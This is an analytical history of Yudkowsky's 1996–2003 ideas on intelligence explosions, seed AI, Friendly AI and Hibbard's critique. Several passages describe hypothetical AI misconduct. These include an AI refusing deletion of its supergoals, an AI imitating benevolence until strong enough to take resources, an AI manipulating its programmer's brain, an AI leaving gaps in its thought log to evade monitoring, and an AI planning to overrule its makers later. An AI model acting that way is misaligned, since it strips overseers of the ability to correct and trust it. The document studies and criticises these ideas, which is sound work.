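The argument applies the simplest model of an intelligence explosion, in which each step takes half as long as the last, to computer speed. Speed doubles about every two years of researchers' work. If the researchers are themselves programs running on the computers, they still need two years of their own "subjective" time for each doubling, but the calendar time halves. The first n doublings together take

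2 + 1 + 1/2 + … + 2/2ⁿ⁻¹ = 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years.

After ten doublings, computers are about a thousand times as fast, and only a day and a half of the four years is left. The twentieth doubling takes about two minutes. In this calculation, speed becomes infinite four years after the first AIs as capable as human researchers start work. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Chalmers credits the researcher Ray Solomonoff with setting out the argument in 1985.

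The dates in Yudkowsky's essay need care because he kept revising it. Version 1.2.5 of *Staring into the Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is dated 27 May 2001. The passage that Hanson quoted in September 1998 expects computers to match people around 2035. A blogger's copy in Papworth (2005), *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, gives 2021 and adds that Yudkowsky would personally like to do it sooner. Chalmers cites 2021 as Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction, but that date may come from a later revision.

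The series depends on several assumptions:

- The AI researchers are as capable as the people they replace, and there are enough of them.
- Each doubling takes the same amount of thought as the last, however many have gone before.
- Thinking is the only thing that takes time.
- No physical limit stops the doublings.

Even if all four hold, the series shows only that computers get faster. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. Yudkowsky had posted a version of the series to the list in November 1996. Hanson (1996) immediately replied in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* that "Computer power does not equal smartness." In the same thread, Eugene Leitl (1996) denied that computer power was still doubling every two years, because the speed at which machines could move data in and out of memory was hardly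 rising.

Later events support Hanson's point. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999, updated 2000), Yudkowsky put the brain's power at about 10¹⁷ operations a second and noted that IBM hoped to build a machine within a factor of a hundred of that by 2005. If the largest computers had then doubled in speed every two years, they would have caught up around 2018. The American supercomputer Summit did pass 10¹⁷ operations a second that year, but nobody had a program that could use it to think like a person.

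In 1998 Hanson added that humanity had tripled since 1930, but computers had not begun to double in speed three times as often, and that no one would expect to halve the doubling time by hiring twice as many computer researchers. This objection is weaker than it looks, because twice as many researchers have to divide the work and keep each other informed, and some steps must wait for others. A researcher who thinks twice as fast gets through all the steps in half the time.

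Damien Sullivan, also on the list, made a better objection. Engineers already used computers to lay out and test the next generation of chips, so the loop Yudkowsky described had been running for years, and it had produced steady doubling without acceleration. Yudkowsky could answer that human thought was still the slowest part of the loop, so speeding up the rest had made little difference. But once machines replace the people, something else becomes the slowest part. Suppose building and testing hardware always takes six months of what begins as a two-year cycle, and the rest takes half as long each time. The doublings then take 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months, and never less than 6. The first five take about five years and five months. After that, speed grows roughly fourfold a year but never becomes infinite.

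Yudkowsky conceded much of this, replying to Hanson that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback, that it did not describe a plausible situation, and that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. He still called the series pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought. He argued that once technology can enhance intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how far progress has already gone, and that such feedback tends to run to extremes.

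The gain from self-improvement depends on how strong the feedback is. If a 1% improvement makes a further 0.5% possible, which makes a further 0.25% possible, and so on, the total gain is only 2%. Yudkowsky's other reason was confidence in his own AI design, which nobody had tested. At 19, he wrote that with as much computing power as a human brain and the help of a "Manhattan Project", he thought he could have a superhuman AI running within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

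The series also has nothing to do with the machines' goals, apart from a wish to build faster computers.

### A seed AI without instructions

The untested design was *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which Yudkowsky published in 1998. It described a seed AI, which starts out less intelligent than a person but understands its own design well enough to improve it. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) summarised the main idea, which was to build the AI partly from modules, each for one domain. A module would let the AI represent things in its domain, notice simple facts about them, understand what they are for, and invent new ones that serve a goal.

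The most important domain was computer code. People have a visual cortex but no equivalent for programs, so Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter working pixel by pixel. An AI with a "codic cortex" might become an excellent programmer while remaining poor at most other things, so it could start improving itself well before reaching human level overall. He thought the best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had produced promising results in playing games and designing circuits.

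In 1959 Good wanted to give machines the aim of serving human beings, but in 1998 Yudkowsky thought it dangerous to impose any such aim. The machine's idea of "serve" or "humans" might change until the instruction meant something terrible. He wanted the AI to hold only goals that it could support by reasoning, starting with a provisional goal of becoming intelligent enough to find out what was worth doing. He expected that if its reasoning broke down, its goals would collapse too, leaving the machine inert.

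Yudkowsky was right, as Wiener had been, that a short instruction is a fragile safeguard. But his remedy covers only errors that leave the machine without a conclusion. People who reason badly often reach wrong conclusions with great confidence. A machine that did the same would act on its mistaken goal, and Yudkowsky had deliberately left out any concern for people that might have held it back.

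### The argument from objective meaning

His view of ethics allowed him to accept that risk. The 1999 FAQ begins with the claim that humanity's role in the cosmos is to become or create its successors, and it includes the hope of living to see the "ultimate ends of existence". Yudkowsky did not claim to know those ends. He thought people were probably not intelligent enough to discover them, so it made sense to create somebody who could.

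Set out in steps, his argument is as follows:

1. Either life has an objective meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others whatever anybody wants, or it has none.
2. If it has one, a superintelligence is much more likely than people to find it, and will act on it once found.
3. If it has none, no choice matters.
4. The best thing to do is therefore to reach superintelligence, and to reach it soon.

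This is a calculation of expected value, in which one multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. Let p be the probability that an objective meaning exists and V the value of fulfilling it. Let a be the chance that somebody fulfils it if people hurry towards superintelligence, and b the chance if they hold back. Then

value of hurrying = p × a × V + (1 − p) × 0,

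value of holding back = p × b × V + (1 − p) × 0.

With a = 95%, b = 20%, V = 1,000 and p = 10%, hurrying is worth 95 and holding back is worth 20. If p is only 1%, the values fall to 9.5 and 2. Hurrying is worth more for any p above zero, as long as a is larger than b, so by this argument someone who is almost certain that life is meaningless should hurry just as much as someone who is sure that it isn't.

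Yudkowsky reasoned in much this way in his 1998 post. "Either life has meaning, or it doesn't", he wrote, and said that his dedication to the Singularity hardly changed as the probabilities of the darkest outcomes, including the death of everyone, varied between 0% and 90%. When he wrote *Staring into the Singularity*, he had been sure that the "Powers" (Vinge's name for superintelligences) would be ethical, and that he would therefore survive and become one. By September 1998 he was still sure that they would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms.

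He had thus dropped the promise to people but kept the conclusion. In *The Singularitarian Principles* he added that if superintelligences broke humanity up, they might be right, and people enhanced enough to understand the issue would agree and commit suicide. Like Moravec, Yudkowsky welcomed machines that replaced people, but his reason was that he expected them to know best, while Moravec considered them family.

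### Whether a clever enough mind must do right

The second step contains the claims that a superintelligence would be good at finding moral facts, if there are any, and that it would act on them. The first claim is reasonable, but the second is much less clear.

The best support for this comes from moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right always brings some motivation to do it. The view is attractive because if a man says it is wrong to torture animals but feels no reluctance to do it, we suspect that he doesn't really believe it and is only repeating what other people say. If internalism is true, a machine that discovered what is right would want to do it to some extent, and a machine with no other desires would have no competing motive.

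Yudkowsky argued from the history of ideas. He thought that earlier minds would have got the deepest moral questions wrong because they had not yet found the relevant arguments, and that he would have done the same five years before. He expected at least as many fundamental arguments to remain undiscovered. Anyone who argues against relying on intelligence is also using intelligence. People have sometimes improved their behaviour by reasoning, as when arguments about human equality helped to end slavery.

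But internalism connects motivation with moral judgement, not with intelligence. A machine could learn exactly which acts people call wrong, predict their verdicts on new cases perfectly, and treat this as information about people, like their blood groups. An internalist would say that such a machine is not really making moral judgements. That may be so, but the machine would be just as clever and dangerous, and internalism does not explain why every clever mind must come to make moral judgements.

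Internalism also implies only that someone who believes he should do something has some motivation to do it. Most people know somebody who sincerely believes he should drink less but still drinks too much. Arguments against slavery, when they worked, worked on people who already had some sympathy for others and some wish to be able to justify themselves, and a machine might have neither.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar objection during Hanson's 1998 discussion. He thought it was a mistake to expect any sufficiently intelligent being to rebel against its purpose and adopt a worthier one, because that tendency was at most a law of human psychology. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build it.

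Yudkowsky could have replied that he didn't need every clever mind to be good, only the one he meant to build, and that he meant to build it to look for the right goal and adopt it. This is a better claim, but it makes his optimism conditional. Superintelligence would be good if its builders succeeded in giving it that disposition, and a rival's superintelligence might lack it. Builders would then have a reason to slow down and check.

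The 95% figure for *a* covered both finding the meaning of life and acting on it. If the machine is 95% likely to find it but only 10% likely to care, *a* falls to 9.5%. With *p* at 10%, hurrying is now worth 9.5 and holding back is worth 20.

### Whether nothing else is at stake

The third step is that if life has no objective meaning, no choice matters, and there is a respectable case for it. People usually assume that their aims are really worth pursuing. If nothing is, they are wrong, and their preference for human survival is something evolution gave them because it helped their ancestors reproduce. Someone who wants to do what truly matters, and not just what he happens to want, has no reason to give that preference any weight.

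The reasoning about probabilities is sound too. Someone deciding how to act can ignore possibilities in which every act has the same result. A woman who can't tell whether a fire alarm is connected should still press the button, because pressing it makes a difference only if the alarm is connected.

But the acts do not have the same result. Even if life has no objective meaning, a toothache still hurts, and parents still love their children and want them to live, so these things matter to somebody. Few people who become convinced that there are no moral facts stop caring whether a lorry hits them. Their caring is not a mistake, because if there are no moral facts, they have no fact to be wrong about.

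Yudkowsky conceded in 1998 that morality might be arbitrary and depend on the observer, in which case his policy could be suicidally wrong. He answered that rational goals, even hypothetical ones, took precedence over arbitrary ones. *The Singularitarian Principles* describes a possible future, which he called the Apotheosis, in which every person has endless life and endless growth. He wrote that if there was no ultimate good, this was the meaning he would choose. But someone who would choose one future over another in a universe without objective meaning thinks that something is at stake there, so the calculation should not give that case a value of zero.

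Suppose everything people care about is worth 1,000 on the same scale as before, and that hurrying makes them 30 percentage points more likely to lose it. With p at 10%, the gain from hurrying if life has an objective meaning is 0.1 × 0.75 × 1,000 = 75. The loss if it has none is 0.9 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 270. Hurrying is now the worse choice unless p is above about 29%, so the choice depends on the probabilities that Yudkowsky thought he could set aside.

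He could object that the two values do not belong on the same scale, because what truly matters must outweigh what people merely want. This objection again assumes that rational goals take precedence, and the conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. If any chance of an objective good outweighs everything people love, they should sacrifice all of it for a one in a billion chance of that good. Most people would take that as a sign that an earlier step in the argument was wrong.

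### Outrunning nanotechnology

Even if the argument worked, it would show only that people should reach superintelligence eventually, because a machine that arrived in 2050 could discover the meaning of life as well as one that arrived in 2005. Yudkowsky needed further reasons to hurry, and he gave them in *The Plan to Singularity*. He announced the plan on 1 January 2000 in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), with a target date of 2010, though in the plan itself he called 2005 preferable.

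Yudkowsky's main reason for speed was nanotechnology. He expected its development to lead to a short, planet-wide war that might kill everyone. He thought somebody would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people could choose only which came first. The plan was therefore to "outrace nanotechnology" with a seed AI. He defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system and so permanently prevented the Singularity. He added that widespread war and billions of deaths would probably count as at least a partial failure. By the main definition, though, it would not be a failure if a superintelligence killed every human and survived.

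One might expect somebody so afraid of nanotechnology to want a ban on it. Yudkowsky opposed one, and *The Singularitarian Principles* gives his reasons:

- A ban in the western democracies would leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists.
- For everyone who loves one technology and fears another, somebody else feels the reverse. If each camp tries to suppress the other's work, less far-sighted people will end up in charge of both.
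- A law against nanotechnology would prepare the way for laws against AI.
- People can't trust themselves to know which technologies the future needs. Nanotechnology might turn out to be necessary for building the hardware for AI.

He did support stopping the spread of dangerous technologies that already exist, such as nuclear weapons. The first reason is much the same as Vinge's argument against bans and has the same weakness. The last is an admission of ignorance, but it also counts against racing to build an AI, since someone who can't tell whether it is safe to stop a technology can't easily tell whether it is safe to rush one.

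Racing to build superintelligence before nanotechnology makes sense only if superintelligence is much less likely to destroy everyone. Yudkowsky thought it was, because an intelligence can have a conscience and would at least not be "blindly destructive". He was again claiming that a clever enough mind does what is right. If that claim is doubtful, the race may only replace the danger from nanotechnology with a danger from superintelligence.

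Yudkowsky's second reason for speed is more moving and doesn't rely on ethics being objective. About 150,000 people died every day, and he wanted his four living grandparents to survive until the Singularity. He wrote that he could look any abused child, cancer patient or starving beggar in the eye because he was working to end all such suffering.

Delay does mean more deaths, which can be weighed against the risk of extinction. Deaths at that rate come to about 55 million a year, and in 2000 there were about 6.1 billion people, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 61 million expected deaths. Generously assuming that a superintelligence would prevent all ordinary deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.9 percentage points. This counts only people already alive, and anyone who also cares about later generations should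 accept a year's delay for a much smaller reduction.

### Friends of the Singularity

*The Singularitarian Principles* was meant for the people who would carry out the plan. The surviving text, version 1.0.2, is dated 1 January 2000, but Yudkowsky revised it on 19 April 2001, so its remarks about Friendly AI must be later additions. By October 2000 he had noticed that the Principles needed work, as he mentions in passing in *Re: v2.5 vs v3.0* (Yudkowsky, 2000).

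Four of the principles defined a singularitarian as someone who wanted greater-than-human intelligence, worked for it, expected it to come from technology and not magic, and wanted it for everyone. Yudkowsky explained the last principle by comparing singularitarians to libertarians, who advocate liberty for society and not just for themselves. Singularitarians could believe that the Singularity would turn people into gods, as long as they thought everyone could become one, or that it would exterminate humanity, as long as they expected to die too.

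This excluded people who hoped to seize power over the universe, and it shows that Yudkowsky wasn't seeking a private advantage. But accepting a risk for oneself doesn't entitle anyone to impose it on others. He used the term "Shiva-Singularity" for the case in which any superintelligence would kill everyone. He thought this might still be a goal that all humanity could share, since dying to create something better was less pointless than dying of old age. He didn't propose asking people whether they agreed, though some might.

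The plan relied on most people not paying attention. Yudkowsky thought the easiest and safest path would involve rich supporters in Silicon Valley, politicians who did not interfere, and supercomputer companies that either believed in the project or deliberately ignored it when it ran the final program. He doubted the project would stay secret. If governments restricted AI research, the programmers might have to move to Australia or China, or work anonymously over encrypted connections. Turing and Good had left it unclear who would look after humanity's interests. Yudkowsky gave the job to a small group of volunteers who were not accountable to anyone else or, under another of his principles, to one another.

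Yudkowsky and his supporters founded the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, in July 2000. *The Plan to Singularity* had proposed it as a nonprofit that could take tax-deductible donations. The institute would pay for a first prototype, support volunteer programmers, fund the team that built the final seed AI, and give other projects an administrative centre. Yudkowsky expected it to begin with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen staff once it had a major sponsor.

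The strategy changed almost at once. The plan had called for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and improve, and for an industry of companies using it to make programming cheaper. The profits would draw in far more talent than a charity could afford. In a note added after the founding, Yudkowsky wrote that a better understanding of seed AI might make most of this unnecessary. The institute now intended to build the AI in three stages with a private research team. This would need less money and attract less attention, but fewer outsiders would be able to examine the work. The institute's original task list covered money, programmers, legal help and publicity, but assigned nobody to work on the finished machine's goals.

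## Creating Friendly AI, 2001

In September 2000, Yudkowsky began work on the finished machine's goals, which the Singularity Institute's first task list had left out. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) explained that he had interrupted *Coding a Transhuman AI* to write a "small subpaper" on the subject. By April the subpaper was more than twice as long as the rest of the work. On 3 May, KurzweilAI.net published a short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), which defines a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, good for humanity. The Institute launched the full text on 15 June.

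In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) applied the idea of Friendliness to any AI advanced enough to make plans in the real world, including one far beyond human level. He ruled out every method that works only while the AI is stupid or misinformed, because it would fail as the AI improved. He thought the hard part was building an AI that wanted to learn what Friendliness is, rather than deciding which actions are Friendly, because an AI clever enough to be dangerous would be good enough at learning to work that out if it wanted to.

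*Creating Friendly AI* offered a provisional account of what the AI should learn. Its short summary for human readers included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", and Yudkowsky expected most moral questions to come down to what each individual wants. In the most extreme case he considered, a superintelligence would act as an operating system for all the matter in human space. Killing someone without permission would then be as impossible as breaking a law of physics.

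### A mind without human instincts

A person punched in the nose gets angry and often hits back. Yudkowsky argued that a young AI would notice only that a fist had hit its nose, and might decide to stand somewhere else next time. If it realized the punch was deliberate, it might politely ask the attacker to stop wanting AIs to be punched. It would hit back only if it discovered that retaliation changes how people behave later and concluded that this served its goals. People skip this reasoning because evolution gave them an instinct to retaliate, a complicated mechanism that does not appear in a program by accident.

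Yudkowsky said the same of selfishness. Natural selection worked mainly on individuals, so human drives centre on the person who has them, but an AI's goals need not centre on the AI. It might protect its memory chips because it needs them for its work, as people look after a computer without caring about its welfare. It would have no selfish side to suppress, because nobody would have given it one. Resentment and the urge to overthrow the chief come from tribal politics, in which status helped decide who got food and mates. He thought the human tendency to abuse power had evolved too.

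Even self-flattering beliefs have an evolutionary explanation. Yudkowsky imagined four equally able candidates for chief of a tribe. The one who wrongly believes that he would do far better than the rest has an advantage, because his listeners are good at spotting liars and he can make big promises without lying. An AI without that evolutionary history would be no more likely to overrate itself than to overrate anything else.

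This answers Wiener's worry about clever slaves, but it doesn't make an AI safe, and Yudkowsky did not claim it did. One of his examples is a traffic controller that values only fast-moving traffic. It might start running over pedestrians without hating them, because the thought that this is bad has never occurred to it.

The argument about evolution removes only one motive for harming people. A machine with no selfish instinct could still have another that is just as dangerous, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the machine continues to exist and has plenty of resources. Yudkowsky saw part of this in 2001, when he wrote that any intelligent AI, even one that wanted only to build a 200-foot cheesecake, would find it useful to cooperate with people as long as they could hurt it or had something to offer. The incentive would disappear once the AI no longer needed them. Nine years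 later the Institute gave this danger much more prominence. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) warned that AIs without any malice might take the resources people need to live, and might imitate benevolence until they were strong enough to do so.

*Creating Friendly AI* also assumes that programmers start from a blank slate. A machine trained to imitate human writing may pick up boasting or resentment along with grammar, because it can copy these patterns without having to evolve them. Yudkowsky expected his AI to read archives of the Internet to learn about people, not to acquire its character from them.

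### Against rules and against control

The best-known proposal for safe machines was a short list of laws like those in Asimov's stories, for example that a robot must never kill a human. Yudkowsky understood the appeal of a rule without exceptions, since any exception might become a loophole. But he asked whether a doctor is unfriendly for giving a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who has requested it. He thought people who drafted ever longer lists of prohibitions were working on the wrong problem.

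Yudkowsky traced their fears to two kinds of story. In one, a djinn resents its master and deliberately twists his wish. In the other, a golem has no resentment but takes its orders literally and digs a ditch ten miles long. But someone who decides to cross the street doesn't wonder whether to pave it over or spend the rest of his life crossing it, because the wish arose in his own mind, which contains everything he needs to interpret it. Yudkowsky concluded that programmers should give the AI whatever in their own minds produced the wish, rather than a carefully worded version of it, so that the AI would form the same wish by itself. He called this "unity of will".

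The street example shows that a mind can interpret its own wishes sensibly, but not that programmers can identify what does the interpreting in their own minds, or write it down. Doing so is much harder than drafting rules.

Yudkowsky also rejected what he called the adversarial attitude, which treats the AI as a prisoner who may revolt. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost", he wrote. This follows from his advice that designers assume the AI can rewrite itself, hide its thoughts and build things atom by atom, since no form of confinement would hold such an AI for long.

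He still wanted safeguards, but expected a Friendly AI to help build them, since it too would want protection against a programming error or a stray particle of radiation that corrupted its goals. One such safeguard was a log of the AI's thoughts. Checking a complete recording would mean replaying it, which would take as much computing as the AI had used since it began running. A system that needed less computing would write readable summaries to a file that nobody could alter, so that any intention to hide something would appear there before the AI could act on it.

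But people need safeguards most when they have failed to make the AI Friendly and have not noticed. Such an AI might help just as willingly as a Friendly one, but leave a gap in the log. Good's docility proviso had a similar weakness. Yudkowsky noted that searching for hidden thoughts requires tools that people have built without any help from the AI, and predicted that programmers would find this requirement extremely onerous.

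### How a subgoal gets and loses its value

In the design, Friendliness is the AI's only supergoal, the one goal it pursues for its own sake. It pursues everything else as a subgoal, because it expects this to lead to Friendliness. A subgoal's value is the value of the goal it serves multiplied by the probability that it will bring that goal about, minus any value lost in pursuing it.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with an AI that wants to make a loud noise, which it values at 100. During a thunderstorm its camera and microphone show that flashes of light come before loud noises. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the flashes cause the noises, in which case a flash should work 95% of the time. It can produce a flash with a computer monitor at a cost of 1. Flashing the monitor is therefore worth

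0.80 × 0.95 × 100 = 76

before the cost, so the AI tries it, and nothing happens.

In 100 imagined worlds, the theory is true in 80 and false in 20. A silent flash would occur in only 4 of the 80, but in all of the 20. The chance that the theory is true therefore falls to 4 in 24, or about 17%, and the value of another flash falls to about 16. That is still worth a cost of 1. After a second failure the chance is about 1% and the value is just under 1, so the AI stops. It wants a noise as much as it did before, but the flash no longer has any value because its link to the noise has failed. (Yudkowsky's own figures differ slightly because he allowed for lightning that strikes at the right moment by chance.)

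A subgoal can also survive many failures if the AI expects them. Suppose the programmers tell the AI that exploring out of curiosity succeeds only once in a thousand tries, but is very useful when it does. If the AI starts out 98% sure of this, its confidence drops to 95% only after almost 950 failures in a row. Yudkowsky used this argument to answer people who feared that an AI with a single supergoal would be too narrow-minded to explore.

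The arrangement matters most for self-improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Friendly future is worth 100 and that a faster version of the AI has an 80% chance of bringing it about, so building that version is worth 80. If the AI discovers that the faster version would stop being Friendly, the value drops to zero and the AI has no reason to build it. But if impatient programmers had made self-improvement a second supergoal worth 80 in itself, the AI might build it anyway. Yudkowsky told programmers never to promote a subgoal in this way, and to explain to the AI why they wanted the subgoal.

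### Friendliness as a hypothesis

An AI's supergoals may be wrong, and an AI that is certain of them has a reason to stop anyone from correcting them. Yudkowsky described an AI with three supergoals whose programmers want to delete the third. If it lets them, its future self will pursue only the other two. The AI judges this change by its present goals, which include the third, so it refuses even if it has no survival instinct.

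His remedy was to make the AI uncertain about its supergoal. Its description of Friendliness would be its best current guess about something outside its own mind, just as its description of the sky is a guess about the real sky. He called this external reference semantics. The programmers' statements about Friendliness then count as evidence, much like instrument readings.

Here is one such step, with numbers chosen only for illustration. The AI gives a 70% probability that a certain action is Friendly. It expects the programmers to approve 90% of Friendly actions and, by mistake, 20% of unFriendly ones. They approve this one. By Bayes' rule, which tells a reasoner how far to change a belief in the light of new evidence, the probability becomes

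(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.63 / 0.69,

or about 91%. If a mistake could kill people, the remaining 9% is far too much, and the AI should ask more questions before it acts.

Yudkowsky's own example assumes more reliable programmers. The AI starts out 90% confident that something is Friendly and expects the programmers to approve an unFriendly thing only 1% of the time, so their approval raises its confidence to 99.86%. Most of this confidence comes from the low rate of mistaken approval. If the AI in the first example had expected programmers to approve unFriendly actions as often as Friendly ones, 90% of the time, their approval would have left its confidence at 70%.

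Uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to accept correction. In Yudkowsky's example, an action has a 90% chance of fitting the current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, so the chance that the action is Friendly is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. A future version of the AI that had learned more would do better, so silencing the programmers would work against the AI's own aim.

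One difficulty is that the AI initially gets its figures for the programmers' reliability from the programmers themselves. Yudkowsky admitted that this was circular but replied that the AI could test the figures. If the programmers state a hundred things with 95% confidence and about 95 turn out to be true, they deserve to be believed. He therefore warned them not to exaggerate, because an AI that found one in five of their "99%" claims to be false would learn to read "99%" as 80%. This is a good reply for factual claims, but an experiment can't show whether an action was right as it can show whether a flash made a noise, and people who are reliable about computers may be unreliable about ethics.

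The second difficulty is that the AI might care about the evidence rather than what it is supposed to show. In one of Yudkowsky's imaginary dialogues, a programmer tells an AI to love its mummy and daddy, and it prepares to turn the universe into copies of him. He patches it so that its real aim is for him to be satisfied with its goals, and it offers to rewire his brain so that he will be satisfied with anything. Yudkowsky saw that an AI would behave like this second version if each goal merely had a number attached that the programmers' statements could raise or lower. "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one", he wrote. An AI that understood Friendliness as something real, for which the programmers' statements were only evidence, would see that altering the programmer doesn't make an action Friendly.

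But a thermometer measures a temperature that exists whether or not anyone reads it. The AI needs an account of what the programmers' statements are evidence of, and the design's two remaining layers are meant to provide one.

### Correcting the makers' mistakes

Yudkowsky thought it nearly certain that the programmers would make mistakes, perhaps fundamental ones. His ideal AI would do the right thing even if all the programmers were wrong about what that was.

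The first of the two layers, shaper/anchor semantics, deals with mistaken moral views. Yudkowsky used the term "shapers" for the causes of a moral judgement, such as factual beliefs, sympathy, a wish to be consistent, and loyalty to one's own side. The AI would learn these shapers rather than just memorise people's judgements. Anchors let the AI discover the shapers from what real people say and do.

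One of his examples from elsewhere in the document shows why this might help. On an imaginary planet, two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, and each believes its own side is safer. An AI that copied its programmers' verdict would copy their mistake if they belonged to the wrong party, but an AI that had learned that the verdict came from a wish to prevent accidents, a factual belief and some party loyalty could keep the wish, check the belief against accident figures and ignore the loyalty.

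The second layer, causal validity semantics, applies similar reasoning to the AI itself. The AI would study how it came to exist and ask whether each step was a good reason for it to be as it is. Its goals come from its code, the code comes from what the programmers intended, and their intentions come from their reasons. If a typing error made the code differ from what they intended, an ordinary program would follow the code, but this AI would treat the error as damage to be repaired, like a reader who drops a belief on learning that it came from a misprint. For the same reason, it would not welcome a fault that left it pursuing a pleasure signal. It could also reject any of the programmers' intentions that came from prejudice.

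To do any of this, the AI needs a standard for telling good causes from bad ones, and that standard must come from the same fallible people. The AI can correct an error that the rest of its values allow it to recognise, but it will preserve an error in the standard itself. Yudkowsky accepted that the AI would need some correct moral content to start with, but hoped that it wouldn't need much. He expected the remaining differences to disappear as the AI corrected itself, so that any competent team would produce the same Friendly AI. This is reasonable for disputes like the one about the road, where both sides want the same thing. It is much less clear for two teams that agree on every fact but disagree about how much freedom to give up for safety.

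Yudkowsky saw nothing wrong with an AI that privately marks an instruction as mistaken but follows it "because I'm young and unsure", intending to correct the mistake when it grows up. The programmers' control is therefore temporary by design. If the AI has good values by then, this is what everyone should want, because it can overrule its makers when they are wrong. If it has bad values, it can also overrule them when they are right, and nobody will be able to stop it.

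### What had changed since 2000

In 1998 Yudkowsky had deliberately left concern for people out of the machine's goals. In 2001 he made it the only supergoal, to be in place before the AI began its runaway self-improvement. He told designers to assume that the self-improvement would take weeks or hours and that they had to "get it right the first time". The aim resembles Good's 1959 aim of serving human beings, but Yudkowsky also proposed a method. The extermination of humanity now clearly counted as a failure, which it had not under the main definition in *The Plan to Singularity*.

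Yudkowsky still thought that a single self-improving AI would reach superintelligence extremely quickly, and he called this both the most likely outcome and the safest one to plan for. He still hoped that it would understand ethics better than its makers. He now treated the old argument from objective meaning only as a possibility the design should allow for, listing the discovery of an objective morality among the events that might shake an AI's trust in its programmers.

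Yudkowsky's optimism was conditional on making AI Friendly, but he was still fairly confident that he could do it. He gave no probability, but wrote that Friendliness programmers should "oversolve" the problem and hope to look back and say, "We won this cleanly, easily, and with plenty of safety margin." He thought that making Friendliness survive programming errors would not be very hard with a self-modifying AI to write the code, and he repeatedly urged readers not to give up hope too soon. But if the first system to take off were stupid enough, he was not sure that any amount of programming or training could make its good behaviour last.

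Yudkowsky also still preferred speed. Alex_Altair's summary on the Alignment Forum, also titled *Creating Friendly AI*, sets out his reasoning. Part of it is his earlier point that an AI, unlike other dangerous technologies, can have a conscience. A Friendly AI would also help people cope with whatever came next. Delay, on this view, favours careless developers, because faster computers let programmers with little understanding build an AI by brute force but don't help them make it Friendly.

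The point about hardware is a good reason to start work on Friendliness early, but not to reach superintelligence early. Suppose the work needs another twelve years and brute force will succeed in ten. People could then try to finish the work two years sooner or hold back the careless projects for two years. If they instead built an AI in eight years with the work unfinished, they would be the careless project. Holding projects back would need some form of regulation. Yudkowsky's table of contents puts a minus sign next to regulation and relinquishment (giving up a dangerous technology altogether), and a plus sign next to selective support.

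### Hibbard's criticism

The rejection of regulation drew the most forceful published criticism. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, posted *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) to two mailing lists on 9 May 2003 and also put it on his website. He criticized *Creating Friendly AI*, along with a summary of its main features and the Institute's *Guidelines on Friendly AI*, a set of design recommendations based on it.

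Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, objected first that the Institute had ignored politics. Yudkowsky had expected any rules from Congress to be "completely unworkable". He also thought regulation unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to handle Friendliness well. Hibbard replied that the corporations and governments that owned the AIs would make the choices, not the researchers. The most powerful AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, not $5,000, and their owners would want profits or political and military power. He argued that only a strong public movement, with laws and an agency to enforce them, could make such owners protect everybody's interests.

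Hibbard is right that being able to make an AI Friendly is different from having an employer who wants one. Causal validity semantics is supposed to let an AI see through its makers' selfish motives, but a company that wanted an obedient AI could leave it out. The two proposals need each other more than either man's argument suggests, because only something like Hibbard's laws would make such a company use the design, and an agency can't enforce a method that nobody has yet made to work.

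Hibbard next objected that the *Guidelines* relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously, so a rich organisation could interpret them to suit itself. He also objected that the full definition of Friendliness required the AI to study most of humanity in enough detail to separate what all people share from what varies between them. Only a superintelligence could do that, and until then the AI would depend on whatever values its programmers had chosen. Yudkowsky avoided strict definitions because he thought a wish in fixed words was the kind a golem would misread. But Hibbard wanted a standard that inspectors could apply to the builders, and "good" is too vague for that. His objection about the early period is even harder to answer, because a self-improving AI needs sound values before it is clever enough to work them out.

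His last objection was that intelligence requires sensory experience and reinforcement learning as well as Bayesian reasoning. This is more about how to build an AI than how to make it safe, but it matters to the design because the goal system assumes an AI that can represent its goals as explicit beliefs and revise them.

Yudkowsky replied to both lists within six hours. According to Hibbard, the Institute asked him to draft an enforceable regulation, and he did. One defence of the *Guidelines* was that they described minds that derive their own values. Hibbard answered that values can only be derived from values. His argument was stronger, and Yudkowsky himself wrote that the AI needs some correct moral content to begin with.

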